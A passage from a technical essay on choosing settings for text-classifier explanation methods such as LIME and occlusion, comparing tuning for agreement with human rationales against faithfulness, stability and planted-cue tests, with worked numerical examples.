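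A user who needs word scores can mask sentences first, then mask individual words in the three highest-scoring sentences. For the invented prompt, this means estimating 150 sentence scores and about 60 word scores, instead of 3,000 word scores. This method can miss evidence that appears in two sentences, although LIME reduces this risk by hiding many sentences at once.

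## Choosing settings because they raise agreement

Span size, sample count and kernel width all change an explanation, and neither the text nor the classifier determines their values. Someone with a set of annotated texts can settle the matter quickly by trying several values and keeping the one whose explanations agree best with the annotations. This is tuning for agreement. In the notation used earlier, it looks for the settings θ that maximise

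(1/n) · Σ A(E(xᵢ, f, θ), rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the human rationale for text xᵢ, n is the number of texts and A is an agreement score such as token F1. Brinner and Zarrieß tuned in this way when they chose five-token masks for their higher IoU F1.

### Tuning, training and choosing by eye

Two other practices resemble tuning for agreement.

| Practice | What it changes | How people's judgement enters |
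| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning for agreement | The settings θ | Through a score against rationales |
| Training on rationales | The classifier f | Through the training objective |
| Choosing by eye | The settings θ | Through an impression of some heatmaps |

Training on rationales produces a different classifier. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, added a second term to the training objective that penalises a classifier when its attention weights depart from the human rationale. BERT improved when the test texts covered new topics, but the effect varied between tasks and models. If agreement rises after such training, the classifier may have started to use different words. Tuning the explanation method's settings cannot cause this because it leaves f unchanged.

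Even training the classifier can raise agreement without improving its behaviour much. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs. They added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the correct class in up to 95% of the training images. Training objectives that pushed the classifier's heatmap towards the clothing raised the share of attribution there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without a reliable shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in agreement. Dembinsky and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it. Tuning the explanation method's settings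 is the extreme case, because it can raise agreement without changing the classifier's behaviour at all.

In the same study, Dembinsky and colleagues chose their explanation settings by looking at representative examples. They settled on occlusion patches of 12 by 12 pixels with a stride of 8, and on 256 samples for LIME. They didn't use a score to choose, so they could not have overfitted the settings to one. But a person looking at heatmaps of a coat will probably prefer settings that highlight the coat, and nobody can reproduce that person's impression. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes a common habit of showing individual, possibly cherry-picked examples that look reasonable. It warns that visual inspection can't distinguish a plausible explanation from a correct one. Choosing by eye probably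 did little harm in the clothing study, because its main results compare classifiers explained with the same settings.

### The objection

The argument against tuning for agreement is that rationales record what people take as evidence for a label, but a classifier may rely on something else. If so, a setting that raises agreement may do so by hiding what the classifier relied on.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Annotators mark a text without knowing anything about the classifier, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that scores based on such prior knowledge carry no useful information about a model's inner mechanism. The second premise has to be tested, and the results vary. Kamp and colleagues note that classifiers trained to detect arguments tend to learn a topic's vocabulary instead of an argument's structure. In their tests,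 BERT was generally less confident when it saw only the human rationale, so the surrounding text had contributed to its predictions. ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, was generally more confident with the rationale alone.

Varying θ changes the description of the classifier's reasons for a prediction, but not the classifier or the reasons themselves. Picking the description closest to the annotator's marks uses no information about the classifier. This will tend to favour accurate descriptions if the classifier happens to rely on the marked words, but if the classifier relies on other words, it will favour descriptions that leave those words out. Users most need an accurate explanation in this second case.

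The conclusion is hedged with "may" because tuning can hide disagreement only if at least one of the candidate settings hides it. In the review "Slow start, but superb acting. Four stars.", occlusion scores "Four" and "stars" highest for every span from one word to five. If an annotator marked "superb acting", there would be no agreement at any of these spans, so tuning the span couldn't hide the disagreement.

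### A classifier that reads the printed rating

Tuning has more room to raise agreement on a slightly different review: "★★★★ A superb, moving film about two sisters. Verdict: 4/5". An invented classifier starts from 0.45, adds 0.40 if the text contains a rating in either form (stars or "4/5"), and adds 0.05 each for "superb" and "moving". It returns 0.95 for this review. An annotator marks "superb" and "moving" as the rationale.

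Suppose a user explains this prediction with LIME, selects the top two words and tunes the kernel width. LIME samples and weights the copies as in the earlier kernel-width example. With unlimited samples, "superb" and "moving" each score 0.05 at any width. Each printed rating matters only when the other is missing, so its score approaches

0.40 / (1 + exp(1/σ²))

| Kernel width | Score of each rating | Top two words | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness |
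| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.20 | ★★★★, 4/5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.11 | ★★★★, 4/5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | superb, moving | 1 | 0.10 |

Tuning for agreement gives a width of 0.5. The resulting explanation matches the annotator's rationale perfectly but omits the two ratings, which together account for 0.40 of the output. If the website stopped printing ratings, the output for this review would fall to 0.55, and readers of the tuned explanation would not have expected the drop.

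The narrow kernel correctly shows that hiding either rating alone changes nothing, and a user may have good reasons to ask about single deletions. Matching the annotator's marks is not a good reason, because the marks would have been the same for any classifier. Here the deletion test in the last column would have revealed the problem.

### Plausibility and persuasion

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. They consider plausibility and faithfulness useful for different purposes and object to confusing them. In their example, a judge sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome. They advise against using human judgement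 or human-provided labels to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

They also warn against inferring that an explanation is faithful because it is useful. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to distrust the model and would make better decisions, although the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

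In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue" because users want to understand a decision, while a system built for plausibility serves to persuade them that it is right. They discuss a model with one part that selects words and another that classifies the text from those words alone. Their invented example is the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." If "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, a selector trained to imitate human rationales can choose a negative label because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the classifier. A prejudice about a country then looks to the reader like an innocent mistake about one word.

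Tuning LIME or occlusion can mislead a reader in the same way, although it can't teach a classifier to do this. If one setting highlights "Iran" and another highlights "disappointed", someone choosing by agreement with human rationales will pick the second.

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) advise against evaluating or optimising explanations for plausibility in any system that might see wide or critical use. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) They report that plausibility was the most common criterion in a review of earlier work, where 68 of the 181 papers that quantitatively evaluated a new explanation method used it.

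They grant that the explanations are already reasonably faithful. The trouble comes from plausible explanations of wrong predictions, which they call misleading explanations. They prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether a prediction is correct, a person who relies on plausibility to decide when to accept a prediction can't do better than both the person alone and the model alone.

Suppose a model is right 85% of the time and a person working alone is right 75% of the time, whether or not the model is right. When the person rejects a prediction, they substitute their own answer. Someone who accepts 90% of predictions regardless of correctness will be right 84% of the time (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.75), slightly worse than the model. Someone who accepts 95% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones, because the explanations help them catch errors, will be right 91% of the time. If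 tuning then makes all the explanations more convincing, and acceptance rises to 98% of correct predictions and 70% of wrong ones, accuracy falls to 88%.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh therefore see a limited use for plausibility as an intermediate step. One could optimise explanations to be plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. This objective differs from maximising average agreement, and tuning only for the average gives no reason to expect explanations that meet it.

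Another of their arguments seems weaker. They draw a causal diagram in which an explanation's plausibility is independent of its faithfulness once the explanation is given, which requires that the human rationales and the model have no common source. But a classifier trained on labels assigned by people will often pick up some of the words that led them to those labels. Agreement may then carry some indirect information about the classifier, and the case for using agreement begins with this possibility.

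### When agreement is the right goal

Some users don't need to know how the classifier works. A fact-checker with a long post may only want to find the sentence that makes a checkable claim. The human rationale is then the correct answer, so agreement with it directly measures what the user wants, and Goodhart's law doesn't apply. Tuning an explanation method on annotated posts is an ordinary way to build such a search tool. The objection about faithfulness applies only if someone presents the highlighted sentence as the classifier's reason. The fact-checker might still do better with a model trained directly to find rationales.

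Jacovi and Goldberg describe a design that suits this purpose. The classifier makes a prediction from the full text, then a second component picks a highlight, and the system checks that the classifier makes the same prediction from the highlight alone. This guarantees that the highlight supports the prediction, but not that it includes everything the classifier used. In the review with the two ratings, "superb" and "moving" alone give 0.55, which is still positive, so a highlight with only those words would pass the check. That would be acceptable to a fact-checker, but not to an auditor looking for the printed ratings, which the highlight leaves out.

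Another argument is that plausible explanations are easier to understand. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful, and plausible to be intelligible. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, finds that most authors include some version of plausibility in their criteria for interpretability. People do struggle to learn anything from a heatmap that highlights scattered commas. Still, plausibility can't be strictly necessary for understanding. Jin, Li and Hamarneh give the example of a classifier that recognises a bee by the flower next to it. A heatmap that highlights the flower, with a caption naming it, is easy to understand even though the flower is an implausible way to identify a bee.

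*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) treats plausibility as a clinical requirement, because doctors can identify potential errors in predictions by judging how plausible the explanations are. This is a good reason to look at plausibility case by case, but not to maximise it, since a doctor can't use implausibility as a warning if someone has tuned the method until nearly every explanation looks plausible.

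A more persuasive proposal is to use agreement only to break ties between settings that describe the classifier equally well. Choosing the setting that people find easier to read would then not make the explanation less faithful to the classifier. But such ties are hard to establish, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency are imperfect measures, and two settings with nearly equal scores may still highlight different words.

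Agreement can also expose a badly set method when researchers know that the model uses the annotated evidence. In the earlier example of a 510-word text, the annotator had marked exactly the words that the classifier used, so increasing LIME's sample count because agreement kept rising would have been justified. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction in its catalogue of evaluation methods. It classes a comparison with annotations as a test of faithfulness if the process that generated the data uniquely determines the right explanation, and as a test of plausibility if the annotations come from human judgement.

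That knowledge is usually missing for ordinary annotated text. A rough check is to delete all the marked words and see whether the classifier's output falls to neutral. RoBERTa would often have failed this check on the datasets that Carton and colleagues tested, since it kept much of its confidence without the marked words.

### Changing the model but not the explainer

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, defend the pursuit of plausibility against Jacovi and Goldberg. They accept that nobody should adjust an explanation method to convince users. They propose changing the classifier instead, so that a faithful explanation of it becomes more plausible.

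They do this with a second training objective, which rewards the classifier for scoring the correct label higher when given the human rationale than when given randomly chosen words from the same text. A weight controls how much this objective counts relative to ordinary classification. For each dataset, they trained classifiers with a range of weights and compared LIME's explanations with the human rationales. These are the changes, relative to ordinary training, for the classifier they selected for each dataset. They reversed the sign of sufficiency, so a positive change is an improvement in every column.

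| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy, points | Average precision, points | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateXplain, DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| HateXplain, word-count model | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Film reviews, word-count model | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

For DistilBERT, agreement rises modestly with little loss of accuracy, while the word-count model on HateXplain gains more agreement but loses a lot of accuracy. Part of the improvement in sufficiency is to be expected, because the new objective trains the classifier on rationales without the surrounding text.

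This defence doesn't cover tuning for agreement. Resck and colleagues stress that they never adjust the explainer, and they assume that the explanation method is faithful, although they concede that no perfectly faithful method is apparent. They approvingly quote the view that "given the same level of correctness, a higher-alignment explainer may be preferable", which would allow agreement to decide between equally correct settings. It would not justify the narrow kernel in the review with two ratings, because that kernel improved agreement but reduced comprehensiveness.

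### o-MEGA

In *o-MEGA*, Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of both explanation method and settings. Their tool helps explain models that match social media posts with claims that professional fact-checkers have already examined. These models measure the similarity between a post and a claim, and the explanation should show which words made them similar. Five annotators marked the words that explained each match. Discarding pairs without a majority left 512 annotated post-claim pairs.

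The tool tries a combination of method and settings, scores it for faithfulness and plausibility, and uses the scores to choose the next combination. It measures faithfulness with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and plausibility with agreement scores such as token F1 and average precision. In the case study, faithfulness and plausibility each had a weight of 0.5.

The search space was narrow for perturbation-based methods, so the search could only find the best of a few settings. Occlusion could use a mask of three or five tokens. LIME could use 80 or 90 samples, cosine or Euclidean distance, and a kernel width of 450 or 750. With cosine distance, which can't exceed 2 unless the software rescales it, both widths give every copy almost full weight, so choosing between them makes no practical difference. The sample counts are also nearly the same, and for a pair with 100 or more words to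 score separately, neither would give LIME as many equations as unknowns.

The table shows the scores of all eleven methods.

| Method | Average | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.963 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.797 | 0.627 | 0.967 |
| Saliency | 0.794 | 0.621 | 0.966 |
| GAE | 0.787 | 0.615 | 0.959 |
| LIME | 0.781 | 0.599 | 0.962 |
| Feature ablation | 0.779 | 0.597 | 0.960 |
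| Word-level occlusion | 0.776 | 0.605 | 0.946 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.757 | 0.563 | 0.952 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.730 | 0.516 | 0.943 |
| Input × gradient | 0.716 | 0.497 | 0.935 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.641 | 0.354 | 0.927 |

Kriš and colleagues recommend occlusion based on these results. They weighted plausibility and faithfulness equally, but plausibility largely determines the average because it ranges over 0.321 and faithfulness over only 0.040. On faithfulness alone, gradient SHAP would come first and occlusion third, although the gap is tiny. Gradient SHAP would overtake occlusion only if faithfulness had more than 92% of the weight, so in practice this was mostly tuning for agreement. The narrow spread in faithfulness could mean that the methods describe the model about equally well, or that the score barely distinguishes between them.

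The best occlusion setting used a five-token mask and a stride of one token. Feature ablation, which hides one unit at a time, had nearly the same faithfulness (0.960) but much lower plausibility (0.597). Smoothing by the longer mask may therefore explain much of occlusion's advantage in plausibility, and the control with smoothed single-word scores would show how much.

The winner also changed between search runs. Kriš and colleagues compared several search algorithms. Some optimised a single combined score, while others treated faithfulness and plausibility as separate goals. For runs with separate goals, the last column is the unweighted average of the two published scores.

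| Goal | Search algorithm | Trials | Winner | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined score | Exhaustive | 35 | Saliency | 0.784 |
| Combined score | Gaussian process | 14 | Saliency | 0.780 |
| Combined score | TPE | 14 | Saliency | 0.784 |
| Separate goals | Exhaustive | 35 | Occlusion | 0.802 |
| Separate goals | TPE | 14 | Occlusion | 0.790 |
| Separate goals | NSGA-II and NSGA-III | 14 each | Saliency | 0.782 |

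A search of 14 trials can easily miss the best combination, so disagreement among the short runs isn't surprising. The two exhaustive searches are harder to reconcile. If both had tried the same 35 combinations on the same pairs with equal weights, the first should have returned occlusion at 0.802 rather than saliency at 0.784. Something must have differed, perhaps the pairs, the candidate settings or how the scores were combined. Kriš and colleagues call saliency optimal in one comparison and occlusion optimal in the other. A user who ran the tool once would have received one of these answers with no sign that the other was possible.

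### The best of ten equal settings

The search also seems to have used the same annotated pairs to choose the settings and to score them, since Kriš and colleagues describe no held-out set. This is a problem even if agreement is the only goal, because the best score in a search is usually higher than the same settings would get on new pairs.

Suppose a user tests ten settings on 200 annotated documents. All ten have the same true average agreement of 0.40, and for each setting the score varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of a setting's average is then

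0.20 / √200 = 0.014

Some averages will be above 0.40 by chance and others below. If the ten errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. The setting with the highest average will therefore score about 0.422, which is 0.022 too high, although it's no better than the other nine.

In practice the errors are rarely independent, because all the settings are tested on the same documents. A review with sparse annotations, for example, will lower the agreement of nearly every setting. If the errors of any two settings have correlation ρ, the part they share shifts all the averages equally and doesn't change their ranking. Only the rest contributes to the bias, which is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors.

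| Settings tried | Bias, independent errors | Bias, correlation of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.032 | 0.014 |

Masks of four and five tokens will probably give highly correlated scores, while occlusion and a LIME run with few samples may not. The number of documents matters more than the number of settings. Going from ten settings to 50 increases the bias by less than half, but cutting the documents from 200 to 50 doubles it. The bias also shrinks when the settings differ in their true agreement. If one is better than the rest by 0.05, it will nearly always score highest, and its score will be about right.

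If agreement in o-MEGA has a standard deviation of 0.20 per pair, selecting the best of 35 trials on 512 pairs would inflate it by at most about 0.02, and by less if the errors are correlated. Occlusion's lead over gradient SHAP in plausibility is 0.048, so selection bias alone probably didn't produce it. The same bias could affect the results of Resck and colleagues, who picked their preferred classifiers by judgement from results on the test data. Several of their gains in average precision were below one percentage point, and luck in the selection could account for a good part of gains that small.

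Scoring the chosen setting on held-out annotations removes the bias. The user can choose a setting on 100 of the 200 documents and report its agreement on the other 100, where a setting that scored well by chance on the first 100 has no advantage. Using fewer documents for each step makes the choice less reliable and the estimate noisier, with a standard error of 0.020 instead of 0.014. Rotating the held-out documents reduces this loss. The user divides the documents into five groups of 40, chooses a setting on four groups, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been scored. Because different rounds may choose different settings, the average score describes the selection procedure rather than a single setting.

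Evaluating on held-out documents does not answer the objection about faithfulness. Suppose all 200 documents are reviews from the website that prints every rating twice, and the classifier relies on those ratings. A kernel width of 0.5 would give the highest agreement on the first 100 reviews because it leaves the ratings out of the explanations, and it would do just as well on the other 100 for the same reason. The held-out estimate of agreement would be unbiased, but the explanations would still omit the ratings. To discover that the classifier relies on them, the user would have to query it again with both ratings deleted and see the output fall by 0.40.

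## Choosing settings by stability, faithfulness or planted evidence

A user can choose settings without human rationales by testing the explanations against the classifier. The user might keep the settings whose explanations repeat from run to run, or those whose selected words change the output most when removed. The user could also train a classifier to rely on an inserted cue and see which settings reveal it, though this takes more work. None of these tests requires annotators, but each can still favour a bad explanation.

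### Enough samples for a repeatable choice

LIME's selected words can change between runs, and a user rarely knows in advance how many samples would prevent this. S-LIME, the modified method from Zhou and colleagues, works it out during the run. It uses the fact that Lasso adds features to an explanation one at a time. At each step, Lasso takes the feature most correlated with the residuals, which are the part of the classifier's outputs that the linear model hasn't yet reproduced. Let c₁ and c₂ be these correlations for the two leading candidates. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

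c₁ − c₂ > z · √(2v / n)

where n is the sample count and v is the variance, from one sample to the next, of the difference between the two candidates' contributions. If the user accepts a 5% risk that a repeat run would reverse the order, z is 1.645. The factor of 2 allows for the sampling error of the repeat run as well as that of the current one.

Suppose the gap is 0.02, v is 0.25 and n is 1,000. The square root is 0.022, so the gap is only 0.89 times the square root and the test fails. S-LIME then estimates that it needs 1,000 · (1.645 / 0.89)², or about 3,400, samples, draws that many and restarts the selection. A gap of 0.002 would require about 340,000 samples. If the estimate exceeds the user's cap, S-LIME runs once more at the cap without testing.

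Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features, which are 25 hourly measurements from 24 hours of hospital records. They explained the predictions for two patients 20 times each and compared the selected features with the Jaccard index. For one patient, the index for the top feature rose from 0.37 with LIME to 1.0 with S-LIME, and the index for the top five rose from 0.26 to 1.0. For the other patient, the index for the top five rose from 0.18 to 0.78. LIME had 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could use up to 100,000, so the comparison doesn't show how LIME would have done with the larger budget. S-LIME is mainly useful for detecting when a larger budget is necessary.

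S-LIME does not change the kernel width the user set. For the review with two printed ratings, at a width of 0.5, S-LIME would only make LIME omit the ratings more consistently.

### Fit and repeatability in OptiLIME

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) propose OptiLIME, a method for choosing LIME's kernel width. They measure the linear model's fit to the classifier by R², the share of the weighted variation in the classifier's outputs that the model reproduces. They measure repeatability by running LIME several times and checking whether it selects the same variables and gives them statistically equal coefficients. In their experiments, widening the kernel improved repeatability but worsened the fit. The user therefore sets a target R², 0.9 in the paper's examples, and OptiLIME looks for the largest width that meets it.

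The search tries 20 random widths and then 40 more, guided by the results so far. It scores each width by how close its R² is to the target of 0.90, so 0.95 counts the same as 0.85. Visani and colleagues applied OptiLIME to a model of mortality risk with 79 medical variables and reported the explanations of its predictions for two people. OptiLIME chose a different width for each person, so a single width for a whole dataset may not suit every input.

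The expectation that R² falls as the kernel widens comes from smooth curves, which a straight line approximates better over a shorter stretch. Text is different, because even the closest perturbed copy lacks a whole word. For the review with two ratings, with unlimited samples and the same weighting as before, R² first falls and then rises as the kernel narrows:

| Kernel width | R² | Score of each rating |
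| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.001 |

"Superb" and "moving" each score 0.05 throughout. At 0.42, the largest width with an R² of 0.9, LIME again selects these two words and leaves out the ratings that contribute 0.40 to the output. The fit is good because nearly all the weight goes to copies that keep at least one rating, and the ratings make no difference among those copies. Choosing the width by R², which doesn't use human rationales, therefore produces the same misleading explanation as tuning for agreement.

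The explanation wouldn't even be very repeatable, because this review has ten distinct words and a width of 0.42 gives an effective sample size of only about five from 5,000 samples. OptiLIME finds the most repeatable explanation that meets the target fit, but that explanation may still be unstable.

### Prior knowledge and constant explanations

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, reduce the influence of both the random samples and the kernel width by adding prior knowledge. The user supplies an initial guess for each feature's score and says how much confidence it deserves. With a single feature and equal weights on all samples, BayLIME's score is roughly

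(λ · prior + αwn · sampled) / (λ + αwn)

Here "sampled" is the estimate from LIME's regression, n is the number of samples, w is the weight of each sample, α represents how precisely the linear model fits, and λ represents confidence in the prior. With α and w both at 1 and 100 samples, the prior gets 17% of the total weight when λ is 20 and 67% when λ is 200.

The prior can come from explanations of similar inputs, from another explanation method, or from a tool that inspects the model. Zhao and colleagues explained house-price predictions 200 times each and found that informative priors made the rankings more consistent, especially with few samples. They also compared explanations for 5,000 random pairs of kernel widths, and the scores changed less with an informative prior. With an uninformative prior, BayLIME behaved like LIME.

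These improvements follow largely from the formula, since the prior doesn't depend on the samples or the kernel width. The prior also determines whether the explanation describes the model better. On images, BayLIME with a prior from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, did better on deletion tests than LIME or Grad-CAM at intermediate sample counts. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". They also rule out choosing a prior because its explanations look good to people. A prior built from human rationales would have the same problem as tuning for agreement.

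If λ is large enough, BayLIME returns the prior whatever the classifier does. More generally, stability doesn't show that an explanation depends on the classifier. For example, a method could give the first word of every text a score of 1 and every other word a score of 0. With no random step and no kernel, its explanations would never vary between runs or settings, and its Jaccard index would always be 1. For "Slow start, but superb acting. Four stars." it would select "Slow", whose removal raises the classifier's output by 0.10, but it would select the same word for any other classifier.

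A less extreme version of this problem can affect real methods. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe stability as the extent to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. They warn that a limit on how fast explanations may change applies to all small input changes, including those that alter the prediction. They advise maximising stability only among explanations that are faithful enough, which requires a measure of faithfulness.

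### Scoring settings by removing words

The usual measures of faithfulness are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which the user averages over many texts for each candidate setting. Choosing by these measures works well for the review with two ratings. Both favour the wide kernel. Sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.10 at a width of 5 and 0.40 at a width of 0.5. OptiLIME and agreement with human rationales both favour a narrow kernel.

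Problems arise when the score removes words in the same way as the method under test. Suppose a classifier gives "A superb film" an output of 0.90, and the user has to decide whether occlusion should delete words or replace them with a neutral marker. The classifier is sensitive to missing articles, so deleting "A" lowers the output by 0.30, while deleting "superb" lowers it by 0.20. With the marker, the drops are 0.05 and 0.25. Hiding "film" has little effect either way. The explanation is the highest-scoring word, so it is "A" with deletion and "superb" with the marker.

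| How occlusion hides a word | Selected word | Comprehensiveness, deletion | Comprehensiveness, marker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | A | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Neutral marker | superb | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The setting that hides words the same way comprehensiveness does, whether by deletion or with the marker, scores best. This is guaranteed for one-word explanations, because a word's occlusion score is the comprehensiveness of removing it. It is not guaranteed for longer explanations, but the matching setting probably keeps a weaker advantage. The comparison is circular because the user already chose how to hide words when choosing how to compute comprehensiveness.

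This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to know what deletion would do to the output, because deletion is then the right test. Anyone using the score to learn which replacement gives the more faithful explanation should compute it with several replacements, preferably including one that none of the candidate settings uses. Even then, all the replacements could share a flaw, such as producing texts unlike anything in the training data.

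### Faithfulness scores that disagree

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, added two scores to the faithfulness tests that remove words. Sensitivity is the amount of noise that must be added to the numerical representations of the selected words before the prediction changes. Less is better, since it suggests that the classifier depends heavily on those words. Their version of stability tests small changes to the text instead of repeated runs. They replace words with synonyms that barely change the classifier's output, search for the replacements that most disturb the explanation, and correlate the word rankings from before and after the replacements.

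They tested explanation methods on 200 texts from each of three datasets. These are some of their results for BERT on Yelp reviews:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Sensitivity (low is good) | Stability (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.511 | 0.199 | 1.260 | 0.002 |
| Occlusion | 0.480 | 0.192 | 1.135 | 0.662 |
| Gradient length | 0.273 | 0.254 | 1.034 | 0.798 |
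| VaPGD | 0.285 | 0.266 | 1.022 | 0.832 |
| Random scores | 0.166 | 0.383 | 1.641 | −0.254 |

Gradient length scores a word by how steeply the output changes with the word's representation. Yin and colleagues' VaPGD follows that slope for several small steps. LIME has the best comprehensiveness and occlusion the best sufficiency, while VaPGD leads on the other two measures. The scores can disagree without any of them being flawed. In a positive review containing the word "hate", removing the word might change little, but making it more negative could reverse the prediction. Whether "hate" is important depends on which change the user cares about.

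LIME's stability of 0.002 is more ambiguous. Its random sampling can change the ranking even when the text stays the same, and a search for the synonyms that change the ranking most will tend to pick up these changes too. The score may therefore reflect both sampling noise and sensitivity to synonyms, and a higher sample count would address only the noise.

The sensitivity score has a similar circularity problem. Yin and colleagues search for the noise with projected gradient descent, which VaPGD also uses to score words. But plain gradient length comes close to VaPGD on this measure, so the shared technique probably explains only a small part of VaPGD's result. Both methods still rely on the classifier's gradient, which also guides the search for noise.

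Even a single score can rank methods differently for different classifiers. On the same Yelp data, LIME scored best on comprehensiveness for BERT but ranked seventh of nine methods for a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. A setting that scores well on one classifier therefore needs to be retested before it is used on another.

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) worked with classifiers that detect damage in photographs of barley grains. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, they conclude that explanations can't be tuned automatically because no single metric measures their overall quality. Different metrics test different properties, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. The metrics also have settings of their own. For example, a test that gradually replaces pixels needs a replacement colour, an order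 for replacing them, and a rule for turning the resulting curve into one number.

The conclusion is too strong if taken literally, because a computer can optimise any score it is given. o-MEGA does this with a weighted average, and Tětková and colleagues themselves combine several metrics into one ranking of methods. But their argument does show that software can't determine which score or weights are right. If one setting has better comprehensiveness and another has better stability, which one is selected depends on a judgement that someone made before the search began.

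### Training a classifier on a planted cue

Ordinary texts don't come with a record of which words the classifier used, so every score so far has been a substitute for that knowledge. Planted evidence provides it for part of the text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a type of cue, such as a special token that fixes the label.
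2. Insert the cue into copies of real texts and label them as it dictates. Add these copies to the training data, and make a test set in which every text has a cue.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the first classifier uses the cue.
5. Explain its predictions and rank the tokens in each text.
6. Measure how many of the planted tokens are at the top.

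They used three kinds of cue. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, two tokens indicate one label in one order and the opposite label in the reverse order. For the two-token cues, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so the classifier couldn't rely on either token alone.

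In the step 4 checks, the BERT classifiers trained on mixed data averaged 99.9% accuracy on the test sets with cues, while those trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The cue must therefore have determined the predictions. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point on average, so the classifiers had also learned the original task. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting explanations, recommends the protocol because it establishes what the model relies on, which human rationales alone cannot do.

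Bastings and colleagues then tested LIME with 100, 1,000 and 3,000 samples. The table shows the share of planted tokens that LIME ranked at the top for BERT, with an unknown-word token as the replacement. For two-token cues, it shows the share ranked in the top two.

| Dataset and cue | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 3,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2, single token | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
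| SST-2, token in context | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

SST-2 texts average about 20 tokens, and IMDB reviews are about ten times longer. With 100 samples, LIME usually has fewer perturbed copies than an IMDB review has tokens, which probably explains why the two-token cues on IMDB gained most from the increase to 1,000 samples. Going beyond 1,000 hardly helped. With 3,000 copies of a 20-token text, sampling error should be small, so most of the remaining misses must have another cause.

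The replacement token is one candidate. On SST-2 with the token in context, switching from the unknown-word token to BERT's mask token lowered the share from 0.88 to 0.62. Bastings and colleagues suggest the share fell because the classifier was trained on the task with inputs that included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. But Hase and colleagues found the mask token among the least disruptive replacements for BERT. The better choice may therefore depend on how a classifier was trained, and users can plant a cue to test which token works better for theirs.

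Each result comes from one trained classifier and one run, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The study provides good evidence about sample counts and replacements, but none about kernel width or span size, because it kept LIME's kernel width at 25 and didn't include occlusion.

### Weaker cues and other known answers

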